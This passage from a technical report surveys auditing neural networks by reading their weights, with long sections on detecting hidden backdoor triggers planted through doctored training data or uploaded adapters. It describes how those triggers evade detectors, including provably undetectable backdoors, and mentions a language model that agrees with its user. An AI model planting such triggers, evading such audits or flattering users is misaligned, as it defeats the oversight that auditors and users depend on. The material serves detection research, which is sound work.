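Swapping the units only reverses the order of addition. The network that computes x1 + x2 gives φ(1, 1, 0) + φ(−1, −1, 0), which can be a different total, so this reader can distinguish two networks with the same summary statistics.

Later designs by Navon and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, both from 2023, built the symmetry into every layer of the metanetwork, but someone had to work out the mathematics separately for each kind of architecture. Lim and colleagues avoided this by turning the network into a graph. For the distance network, their method would work as follows:

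1. Draw a node for each input, hidden unit and output. Draw an edge for each weight and store its value there. The biases get one extra node per layer, with an edge to each unit. The result has seven nodes and nine edges, one for each weight.
2. Mark the nodes that aren't interchangeable. The inputs x1 and x2 could be someone's income and age, so they get different marks. The two hidden units get the same mark.
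3. Let every node collect messages from its neighbours and update the numbers it holds. Then update the edges.
4. Repeat this several times, because information travels only one edge per round.
5. Average the numbers on all the edges and use the result to predict the property.

If vᵢ stands for the numbers at node i and eᵢⱼ for those on the edge from j to i, one round is

vᵢ ← B(vᵢ, Σⱼ A(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

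eᵢⱼ ← C(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

A, B and C are small neural networks trained on the model population. The order of the hidden units has no effect because the messages are summed.

A version with fixed rules is simple enough to work out by hand. Each input starts at 1. Each later node multiplies every incoming number by the absolute value of its connection's weight and adds the results, ignoring biases. In the distance network, both hidden units get 1 + 1 = 2, and the output gets 2 + 2 = 4. Swapping the hidden units still gives 4. If h1's incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves, h1 gets 4 and contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the total remains 4. In the flawed version, h3 gets 2 and contributes 100 × 2 = 200, which raises the total to 204.

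If each input changes by at most d, the output changes by at most d times this total. A total as high as 204 deserves investigation, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The distance network and the network that adds its inputs both have a total of 4, because this rule ignores signs. A trained metanetwork can take signs into account, but it has to learn what they mean from examples.

Lim and colleagues' metanetwork handles reordering but not scaling, so a developer could change its prediction by doubling some weights and halving others. ScaleGMN, a 2024 design, handles both. Someone could also widen the network without changing the function it computes, by replacing h1 with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5. The network then has thirteen weights instead of nine, and a reader that averages over edges may give it a different score. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*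 (2026) argues that readers should be invariant to such changes too, and warns that a tiny change in the weights can sometimes shift a metanetwork's output substantially, even if the network's behaviour barely changes.

Language models and many newer image classifiers contain attention layers, which divide their units into groups called heads. Some reorderings within a head leave the network's function unchanged, as does swapping whole heads, but mixing units from different heads usually changes it. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) point out in *Interfaces and Modules* that one earlier graph design allowed such mixing and also ruled out some harmless reorderings. A weight-reading network with that error could treat two networks that behave differently as the same one. Their software works out the permitted reorderings from the model's code, provided the model uses supported operations.

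The size of the networks is the most practical obstacle. In Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' study, an image classifier with about 21 million weights became a graph with 46,951 nodes and nearly 20 million edges. A standard graph metanetwork with more than one round of messages didn't fit in the 64 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor. They solved this by running one round on the full graph and then merging each attention head, and later each layer, into a single node. The final graph had 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further rounds took very little computation. Kozyra and Bronstein group the units that must move together, which reduces a model with 85 million weights from about 84,000 nodes to 301. Large language models have billions of weights, far more than any network in these experiments, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues list models of that size as a remaining limitation.

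### Learned probes

Some readers send a fixed set of inputs, called probes, through the network and make a prediction from its outputs, without processing the list of weights. Unlike in ordinary testing, training chooses the probes, adjusting them together with the predictor to make the outputs as informative as possible about the property of interest.

Parameter symmetry is not a problem here, since networks that behave identically give identical outputs. The method also works for different architectures. Han and colleagues add that it can work with black-box access, because once the probes are trained, an auditor only needs to submit them as queries.

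Probes can overfit to quirks of the training population that are absent from other networks. To reduce this, *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) uses one shared generator to produce all the probes, which forces them to have some structure in common. The paper reports better predictions than earlier methods, with 30 to 1,000 times less computation than other leading readers. ProbeX, a 2025 method described by Han and colleagues, applies the idea to the hidden layers. Another method, for networks that process sequences, chooses each new probe based on the network's outputs for the previous ones.

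Probes give no information about inputs on which the network behaves differently. For example, if the probes are the pairs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), the sound and flawed distance networks both return 0.5 and 0.6. Training might not move the probes into the faulty corner, because gradients outside the corner don't lead there.

| Reader | Input | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Mean, variance and quartiles of each layer | Decision trees or a small network | Ignores which units the weights connect |
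| Autoencoder | The weights, usually in pieces | Compresses them into a code, then predicts from the code | Similar weights can behave differently, and many versions ignore symmetry |
| Graph metanetwork | A graph with one edge per weight | Several rounds of messages between units | Memory use grows with the number of weights |
| Learned probes | The network's outputs for chosen inputs | Predicts from the outputs | Misses behaviour that the probes don't trigger |

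### Early results on accuracy and training data

Unterthiner and colleagues also tested whether their readers worked on networks outside the population they had learned from. Readers that used the 56 statistics had a τ of 0.85 to 0.93 on new networks trained on the same images. On networks trained on different images, τ fell to between 0.60 and 0.80, so the readers ordered 80% to 90% of pairs of networks correctly.

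They then applied a reader trained on the small networks to 216 much larger ones. Since the architectures differed, the reader could use only the statistics of the last layer. Its τ was between 0.28 and 0.59, depending on the width of the networks. The predictions followed the larger networks' accuracy on their training images slightly better than their accuracy on new images, which is the accuracy an auditor would care about.

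Part of the signal in the weights comes from the training settings. A model given only those settings predicted accuracy with an R² of at least 0.918. In one collection, networks trained with plain gradient descent performed much worse than those trained with newer algorithms, and the two groups looked different in a simple plot of their biases. A network that reads weights could therefore predict accuracy by recognising how a developer trained the network, and fail when another developer trains differently.

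An auditor rarely needs to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. A reader with an R² of 0.984 has a typical error of √(1 − 0.984), or about 13%, of the standard deviation of accuracy across the population. If that standard deviation were 12 percentage points, the error would be about 1.5 points. Running the network on 1,000 labelled images is nearly as good, with a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or 1.6 points. It also requires no model population, whereas the 2020 readers needed 15,000 networks, and the team had to measure the accuracy of every one.

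Training data is harder to check by testing. Privacy researchers have studied how an attacker could use a finished model to learn something about its training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it. They call this a property inference attack. The attacker trains some networks on data that has the property and some on data that doesn't, then trains another network to tell the two groups apart from their weights.

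Ateniese and colleagues introduced the method, according to the survey *Inference Attacks* (2024), but it worked poorly on neural networks. Ganju and colleagues argued in 2018 that the arbitrary order of the hidden units was one reason. Their method, which does not depend on that order, raised the baseline's lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points and its highest by 27. At that time, researchers had tried such attacks only on networks with two or three layers, or on single-layer networks for sequences. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) extended them to image networks with up to eight layers.

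In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) tested whether a reader could identify a network's training set from its weights. Volunteers' home computers trained networks to imitate simple machines that turn sequences of inputs into outputs. With five machines and 1,000 networks for each, a reader given the plain list of weights identified which machine each network imitated 100% of the time. With 100 randomly generated machines, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

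These scores are impressive for a reader that ignores symmetry. But the machines behave differently from one another, and every network had learned its machine almost perfectly, so an auditor could have identified the machine by running the network on a few sequences and comparing the outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an auditor can learn facts about training data from weights that can't be learned from behaviour.

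### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Newer readers have brought only modest gains on small networks. Kozyra and Bronstein list published results for predicting the accuracy of small image classifiers. Symmetry-aware readers have a τ between 0.922 and 0.941. ScaleGMN has the highest, and Kozyra and Bronstein's own reader has 0.933. Predictions from the 56 statistics had already reached 0.93 on a similar task in 2020, although the two experiments may have split the networks differently.

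The differences are larger for bigger or more varied networks. Lim and colleagues trained about 30,000 networks of five types, with 970 to 87,658 weights each. A graph metanetwork predicted their accuracy with an R² of 0.975. When it was trained only on narrower networks and tested on wider ones, R² fell to 0.768.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues worked with much larger classifiers. One population was 8,000 saved versions of ResNet-18, a common image network with about 11 million weights. Two others were vision transformers, which use attention. The task was to rank networks by accuracy, and the table shows each reader's τ.

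| Reader | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, a tenth of the training data | Vision transformers, 21 million weights | Vision transformers, 2 to 48 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| SANE (autoencoder) | 0.633 | 0.584 | not tested | not tested |
| Standard graph metanetwork | 0.900 | 0.744 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Version that merges units and layers | 0.902 | 0.860 | 0.940 | 0.863 |

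The last row gives the best of up to four variants in each column, which makes its results look slightly better. Even so, merging helped most where training data was scarce or the networks were large. Summary statistics beat the standard graph metanetwork on both sets of transformers, probably in part because memory limited the metanetwork to one round of message passing on the 21-million-weight models. In the last column, the readers were tested on architectures they had not trained on, but these were all within the same range of sizes as the training architectures.

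The same team predicted how well the classifiers performed on corrupted images. For the vision transformers, the best metanetwork achieved an R² of 0.985, compared with 0.959 for summary statistics. With a tenth of the training data, summary statistics ranked the ResNet-18 networks better than any metanetwork did. An auditor who has the model could corrupt the test images and measure the errors directly, which would also show which corruptions cause them.

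They also trained readers to predict a limit on how fast the output can change, similar to the totals of 4 and 204 above. This is a fair test of the readers because a formula gives the exact answer from the weights, though auditors don't need the prediction for the same reason. The version that merges both units and layers matched the standard metanetwork while training on one-fifth as much data.

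In another common test, each network in the population stores a single picture by taking a position as input and returning the brightness there. Kozyra and Bronstein's reader identified which handwritten digit a network stored 98.18% of the time, without drawing the picture. An auditor could also identify the digit by running the network at every position and looking at the resulting picture.

Kozyra and Bronstein also built a population of 1,200 transformers with 100 different architectures. They recorded each model's overall performance and its errors on different groups of image classes and different corruptions, because two models with the same average can fail on different cases. Their reader ranked networks with unfamiliar architectures more accurately than the other readers they tested, including networks larger than any in its training data. Predicting errors by group sounds closer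 to checking a fairness requirement, but an auditor with representative cases can measure those errors directly.

Predictions of performance may be more useful when there are too many models to test. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Falk and colleagues that predicted the accuracy of undocumented models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They also describe a "model atlas" that arranges thousands of Hugging Face models by similarity. A regulator could use such tools to choose which models to examine first, or to look for relatives of a model with a known fault. A wrong prediction would then waste some time or delay the examination of a bad model, but it wouldn't decide the result of an audit.

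*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts a network's final accuracy while the network is still training. Developers can use this prediction to save money on runs that are going badly, but an auditor normally receives the model after training has finished.

### Checking a claim about training data

Checking training data remains the best use for a weight reader, because an auditor may have no trustworthy records of that data. Suppose a hospital requires that at least 30% of the patients in a diagnostic model's training data were women, and the developer claims 40%. An auditor who doubts this could train 1,000 networks on data with 40% women and 1,000 on data with 10%, train a reader to distinguish the two groups, and apply it to the developer's model.

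The auditor would need medical records similar to the developer's, and would need to know the architecture and roughly how the developer trained the model. Otherwise the reader network may respond to a different learning rate instead of a different share of women in the training data. Training 2,000 networks is feasible if they are small, but not if they are large language models, which can cost millions of dollars each to train.

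The population also limits which answers are possible. A reader trained only on networks with shares of 10% and 40% can only output one of those two values, even if the true share is 25% or the developer used a completely different set of patients. To check the limit of 30%, the auditor would need networks trained on shares just above and below it, which are much harder to tell apart.

Even a correct answer covers only the overall make-up of the data. It doesn't show whether a particular patient's record was included or whether the patient gave permission. *Lessons Learned* studies defences against property inference, which a developer might use to try to hide the evidence. If the hospital's concern is that the model works badly for women, the auditor can compare its error rates for women and men without knowing who was in the training data.

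## Searching the weights for hidden triggers

Hidden triggers give auditors a stronger reason to read a model's weights than doubts about its training data do. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or Trojan, is a rare input pattern that makes a network behave in a way it otherwise doesn't. It might be a small sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a prompt or a colour filter over a whole image. An attacker usually creates one by adding doctored examples to the training data, and can then publish the model as sound.

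Ordinary tests don't reveal the trigger, because the model behaves normally until someone uses it. Guessing is impractical for triggers longer than a word or two. At a billion tests per second, an auditor would need about ten million years to try every five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000. But everything a network does follows from its weights and architecture, so the cause of the hidden behaviour must be there, like the weight of 100 in the flawed distance network. Attackers can hide triggers in the architecture too, so an auditor should examine both. When the cause is in the weights, it is hard to recognise among millions or billions of others.

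### Linear classifiers and the TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2020. In each round, the organisers released a set of trained networks, some with triggers and some without. Teams used them to build detectors, which the organisers then tested on networks the teams hadn't seen.

One of the simplest detectors came from Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. It works in three steps:

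1. Subtract the weights of the pre-trained model that each network started from, rescale the differences, and write them as one long list.
2. Check how well each number separates clean networks from triggered ones, and keep the best 1,000.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the network has a trigger.

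Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered network above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Huster and colleagues' detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on five of the six rounds in their main comparison. On one round of image classifiers, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the best competing entry.

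It isn't clear why this works. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights couldn't separate triggered image classifiers from clean ones because the two groups overlapped too much, even though one might expect a network that has to react strongly to a small pattern to have larger weights. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. The weights contain some evidence of tampering, but an auditor would struggle to explain to a developer what that evidence is.

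Parameter symmetry also hurt the detector. On two sets of networks trained from random weights, whose hidden units have no common order, it scored 0.54 and 0.44. Sorting the values in each weight matrix raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorted lists, like summary statistics, don't record which weight belongs to which connection. Losing that information outweighed the benefit of sorting for networks that started from the same pre-trained model, whose units mostly keep the same order. On one such set, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

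On the sixth round, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks, the detector scored only 0.52. The only entry to do well, with 0.93, used trigger inversion, which searches for a change to the input that activates the hidden behaviour. Weight classifiers can still work on new triggers, though. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the sorting version on one trigger pattern and tested it on another, and it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

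In January 2026, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues confirmed in the programme's own *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that a linear classifier can often separate clean weights from those containing a trigger. They found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks, when the auditor has many comparable examples. It is much less effective on large networks, where the traces of a trigger are too faint to stand out. Huster and colleagues had suspected this, because a network with spare capacity can store a trigger without disturbing its other weights.

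Trigger inversion needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues say it was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. It also gives better evidence, because an auditor who has recovered a trigger can show the developer what the model does with it, whereas a weight classifier produces only a probability.

Metanetworks that ignore the order of hidden units had mixed results in TrojAI. On a round of small cybersecurity networks, one that read the raw weights scored 0.80, while a version that read only histograms scored 0.67. But the raw version needed too much memory for most rounds. It couldn't process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

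Detectors of all kinds tended to overfit to the round they were built for. Many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which an outside auditor may not know. In a late round on language models, four teams got perfect scores. The organisers then tested those detectors on a small set of models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was close to guessing.

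Clean networks also caused false alarms. Some had learned shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. An auditor who flags such a network is wrong about tampering but has still found a weakness, so whoever writes the requirement should specify whether it covers accidental shortcuts as well as planted triggers.

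### Detectors for low-rank adapters

Few people can afford to retrain a large language model, so many download an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that changes what the model does. The most common kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapter replaces it with

W + ΔW, where ΔW = B·A

A low-rank adapter stores its update to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, a tall, narrow B and a short, wide A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update would need about 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 16 stores only 131,072. Anyone can upload an adapter to a public site such as Hugging Face, including someone who has trained a trigger into it. The auditor has much less to search than in a full model, and usually knows which model the adapter modifies.

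Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a trigger is a simple rule, so it should change the weights mainly in one direction. An update's singular values σ measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. The share of the largest,

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

is 0.9 for an update with singular values of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.4 for one with 4, 3 and 3. Doubling B and halving A changes the stored numbers but not their product, so E stays the same. The detector calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in a single layer, and feeds the twenty numbers into a logistic regression.

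A separate detector was built for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 triggered adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 triggered. In one model, the adapters with the most doctored training examples also gave some indication of what the trigger did, because the main direction of the update pointed towards words beginning with "HACK", the output the attacker wanted. This almost never happened with few doctored examples.

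However, the test was easy because the test adapters had the same two triggers as those in training, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to evade it.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested how well detection works on unfamiliar attacks. They used a public collection of 13,300 adapters, with triggers that include an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, calculates similar statistics but for every attention head in many layers, which preserves more information about where the update acts. The table shows its AUROC when they left different things out of its training.

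| Left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the test adapters themselves | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on news classification | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| An attack on adapters that follow instructions | 0.635 |
| One of four closely related adapter types | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| AdaLoRA, an adapter type with a different structure | 0.263 |

A score of 0.263 is worse than guessing. When the detector compared a triggered AdaLoRA adapter with a clean one, it gave the clean one the higher score about 74% of the time. An auditor could not have predicted this failure from the 0.999 score alone.

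Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which had made no errors on its developers' adapters, on adapters made by others. On attacks left out of training, the version's average score was 0.468, which is no better than guessing. Unfamiliar attacks explain only part of this, because on three of the four attacks it scored between 0.41 and 0.64 even after training on the same attack. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since the version Pitzalis and colleagues describe uses five statistics instead of twenty, and the public collection contains only two of the four attention matrices.

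Z-PEFT is fast enough to screen the adapters on a large site. Training took about half an hour, whereas an older detector that reads every adapter weight ran for the full day it was allowed and still scored lower on unfamiliar attacks (an average of 0.840, against 0.943 for Z-PEFT). But Pitzalis and colleagues didn't test Z-PEFT against an attacker who trains an adapter to have ordinary statistics.

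### Weight Oracles

Every detector above learned from examples of triggered networks, which helps explain why they work less well on unfamiliar triggers. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a network's weights. They trained it only on networks with harmless defects, then tested it on triggered networks.

The language model is Qwen 2.5 3B, which has about 3 billion weights. Like any language model, it converts each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it, in this case 2,048 numbers. Weights enter in the same form:

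1. Cut each weight matrix of the target network into rows of 8 or 16 numbers.
2. Multiply each row w by a matrix P, which training adjusts, to produce 2,048 numbers.
3. Add a learned list τ that marks which matrix the row came from, so that the language model receives P·w + τ.
4. Combine the rows with a question in ordinary English, such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?"

The target networks were tiny transformers that sort four-token inputs into ten classes. Each has about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that converts its 1,000 possible tokens into numbers. The language model didn't receive that table, so it couldn't identify which token was the trigger.

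Kabra and colleagues first checked whether a language model can use weights in this form. They trained it to multiply a row of weights by an input and add up the results, as the distance network does when it turns the row (1, −1) and the input (0.9, 0.4) into 0.5. For about 2,000 training steps it did no better than chance, and then its accuracy jumped to around 92%. When they asked it to compute a whole block of the target network in one step, accuracy stuck at 45%. The model had found a shortcut, since it could get 45% right by ignoring the block's weights and looking only at its input. It reached 99% on new networks only when ordinary code split the calculation into five separate steps and handled everything between them.

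The experiment shows that a language model can extract information from weight rows but has trouble combining many of them. An auditor doesn't need a language model for arithmetic that a short program does perfectly.

For the audit task, Kabra and colleagues trained the model on about 4,400 target networks. Some were sound, and others had defects such as dead hidden units, random noise in the weights or an attention matrix scaled up by as much as 1.8 times. The model learned to answer 17 questions about the networks, 13 of which were used to detect triggers. The score for each question depends on how much higher the model rates the suspicious answer than the normal one, and the network's overall score is a weighted average over the questions.

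None of the training networks had a deliberate trigger, but one defect made a single token push the network towards one class wherever that token appeared. Kabra and colleagues describe this defect as the nearest harmless equivalent of a backdoor, which weakens their claim that the triggers were entirely new to the model.

The AUROC was 0.93 on 50 clean networks and 50 with a standard trigger (a token in the first position). It was 0.81 in a separate test that mixed four types of trigger. The table compares the oracle with two hand-made statistics on each trigger type. One is the overall size of the weights. The other combines the size of two attention matrices with how concentrated their singular values are.

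| Trigger | Overall size | Attention statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to look normal on the hand-made statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| In the last position, which largely bypasses attention | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Faint, with 50 times less emphasis in training | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic does slightly better on the standard trigger, the type it suits, but is no better than guessing on the last two types. The oracle never scores below 0.74, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would prefer the oracle, at least among these three.

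The differences in the first two rows are too small to mean much. If the mixed test also had 50 triggered networks, there were only about a dozen of each type, and an AUROC near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.06. Some triggers also left almost no trace. One triggered network had an oracle total of −56.5, compared with −55.5 for a typical clean one.

It's also unclear how much the language model contributes. A simple linear classifier using values from the language model's early layers already reached 0.88 on standard triggers, and Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a much smaller reader trained on the same defects would do as well. Starting from the model that had learned the arithmetic raised the score on standard triggers to 0.974 but lowered the score on faint ones to 0.496, so it didn't help overall.

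On networks this small, an auditor could probably have found most of the triggers by testing. To find a trigger in the first position, the auditor could try all 1,000 tokens there with twenty random continuations each. That takes 20,000 runs, which is very quick for a network with 2,000 weights. Reading the weights would be more useful on large networks with long triggers, but nobody has shown that the oracle works there. A later section covers what scaling it up would require. Nusrat and Nusrat instead gave the raw weights of small networks, including radiotherapy networks with planted triggers, to a general-purpose language model (see the next section).

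### How many flagged models are guilty

At the setting that Kabra and colleagues highlight, the oracle detects 94% of standard triggers and wrongly flags 20% of clean networks. Suppose a regulator uses a tool with these rates to screen 1,000 models, of which 10 carry a trigger:

- It flags 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 of the triggered models.
- It flags 0.20 × 990 = 198 of the clean ones.
- About 207 models are flagged in total, and about 9 of them have a trigger, or 4.5%.

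So more than 95% of the accusations would be false, even though the tool has an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common triggers are, but the meaning of a flag does. If π is the share of models with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that really have one is

π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

Keeping detection at 94% and lowering only the false-alarm rate gives these results for the same 1,000 models:

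| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

If one network in a hundred has a hidden trigger, an auditor needs a false-alarm rate of about 1% for half of the flags to be right, and about 0.1% for nine out of ten to be right. If triggers are rarer than that, which is quite possible, the rate must be lower still.

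Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of these tools that precisely. Kabra and colleagues tested 50 clean networks, so a rate of 20% means ten false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. None of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detectors raised a false alarm on 50 clean adapters, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the rate is below about 6%. At 6%, even if every trigger were detected, only one in seven flagged adapters would contain one. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These models should also be the kind the auditor expects to examine, since results on one collection may not hold on another. A later section covers further checks on weight readers, including the Turing Institute's poisoned language models.

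A tool with many false alarms can still help auditors decide which models to examine first. In the example, the regulator could run a slower method, such as trigger inversion, on the 207 flagged models instead of all 1,000, and that group would still include nine of the ten bad ones. This works only if the slower method can confirm or rule out a trigger. A flagged model is also more likely to have a trigger if there was already reason to suspect it. If the auditor thinks a model has an even chance of carrying a trigger because it came from an untrustworthy source, a flag from the same tool raises that chance to 82%.

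### Triggers that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools will not catch every trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some triggers cannot be found by any efficient method, meaning one whose work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and encryption relies on the same difficulty to keep messages secret.

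According to one part of the result, a malicious developer can take any model and produce a version with a trigger that an auditor with only black-box access can't find in any feasible number of queries. Another part applies only to particular training methods, but for those, an auditor can't tell the triggered model from a clean one even with the architecture, weights and training data. The developer can use the agreed training method and data, and needs to control only the random choices made during training, so records of the method and data wouldn't show whether the model has a trigger either.

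This means no efficient tool can correctly certify that an arbitrary network contains no hidden trigger. An auditor who signs "this model has no backdoor" based on a weight reader is claiming more than any such reader could establish. A better statement would say which reader was used, what kinds of trigger it can detect, and how often it misses them.

The proof shows that a skilled attacker can hide a trigger perfectly in some models, but it doesn't show that ordinary triggers are hard to find. Simple statistics could detect traces of the triggers in TrojAI and in the adapter studies, and catching careless attackers is still worthwhile.

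The theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about particular networks. The earlier proof that the original distance network never outputs more than 1 for inputs in a certain range also rules out any trigger within that range that would push the output higher. Such proofs don't contradict the theorem because they can become too large to finish as networks grow. For a small network with a precisely stated requirement, an auditor who needs certainty should use formal verification instead of a weight reader.

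## Giving a language model the raw weights to audit

The weight readers in the last two sections had to learn from hundreds or thousands of example networks. A general-purpose language model doesn't need such examples. An auditor can paste a network's weights into a prompt as plain text, add the requirement in English, and ask whether the network meets it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues named this approach weight-space programming in their blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026). The name also covers using a language model to write weights without gradient-based training. In a preprint dated one day later, Nusrat and Nusrat used the approach for a complete audit of the radiotherapy networks from an earlier section.

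### What GPT-6 Astra read, repaired and wrote

Takehi and colleagues, four researchers at MIT, worked with GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In one experiment, they gave it the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a small computer game and asked which game it was. Astra answered Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, with 99% confidence. It correctly identified all four games in the test without running any code. However, the prompt helped. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the prompt labelled each input as the player, a moving object, a reward or an obstacle, and that the first layer's weights correspond directly to squares on the board.

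In other experiments, Astra could write Python programs or run the network it was working on. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, the programmer Honnibal (2026) called the blog post misleading because its summary doesn't distinguish between these set-ups.

| Task | Weights in the network | Could Astra run code? | Could it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
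| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 171,664 | No | No | The car gets past a strip it had never crossed |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,486 | No | No | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 correct |
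| Stop a language model repeating itself | 0.8 billion | Yes | Up to 50 rounds | Maths score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Say which of two language models learned to agree with its user | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |

Astra repaired the car network in a single reply by changing 6,073 of its weights (3.5%). To write the Breakout network, it started with the game's rules and source code and a list of zeros, and filled in only 815 of the 20,486 weights. The first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second moves the paddle there. The score of 25 comes from a network with the same architecture, trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. According to Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, that training was probably poorly tuned, so the comparison makes Astra look better than it should.

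The repair of the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B drew the most attention and depended least on reading raw weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the repair in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. In 85 of its first 96 answers, the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Astra traced the loops to a pattern that two of the model's layers add to its activations, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of maths answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the maths score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The Qwen edit therefore removed an obstacle and probably didn't add mathematical ability. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) reports work at UC San Diego showing that the edit amounts to activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a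 model's activations in a fixed direction. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem.

The failure in the last row matters most to an auditor. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes can give bad advice to anyone who starts with a mistaken belief, and an auditor might hope to find this kind of fault by inspection. Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of the two models had the fault, but it could when given their attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others. Those patterns are activations, so an auditor has to run the model on some text to get them.

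Takehi and colleagues published the complete logs of their experiments, which makes the results easier to check. But Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the findings rest on three or four correct answers about small problems the team designed. None of the experiments checked a network against a written requirement.

### A protocol with four rules

The radiotherapy networks either pass a request to automated planning or escalate it to a physicist. They use eight inputs: the dose that should cover the tumour region, the dose cap at the hottest spot, the dose limit for the jawbone, the volume of jawbone inside the tumour region, the volume of that region, the dose limit for the spinal cord, the lowest cord dose the patient's anatomy allows, and a flag for missing structures.

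The protocol requires a network to escalate a request if at least one of these rules applies, and to pass it otherwise:

- Hot spot: the coverage dose is above the cap.
- Jawbone: more than 0.1 cubic centimetres of jawbone must receive the coverage dose, and that dose is above the jawbone limit.
- Spinal cord: the cord limit is below the lowest dose achievable.
- Missing structure: the request sets a goal for a structure that nobody has outlined on the scan.

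The jawbone rule takes some arithmetic. At most 5% of the tumour region may receive less than the coverage dose, so the volume of jawbone that must receive it is

forced volume = jawbone inside the region − 0.05 × volume of the region

If the region measures 150 cubic centimetres and contains 15.3 cubic centimetres of jawbone, the forced volume is 15.3 − 7.5 = 7.8 cubic centimetres. With the doses from the earlier example, 66.5 gray for coverage and a jawbone limit of 53.1 gray, both conditions hold, so the network should escalate.

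This requirement is unusually complete. It gives a range for each input (55 to 78 gray for the coverage dose, for example), specifies the right answer for every possible input in those ranges, and sets a tolerance, so disagreements within 0.3 gray or 0.3 cubic centimetres of a threshold don't count.

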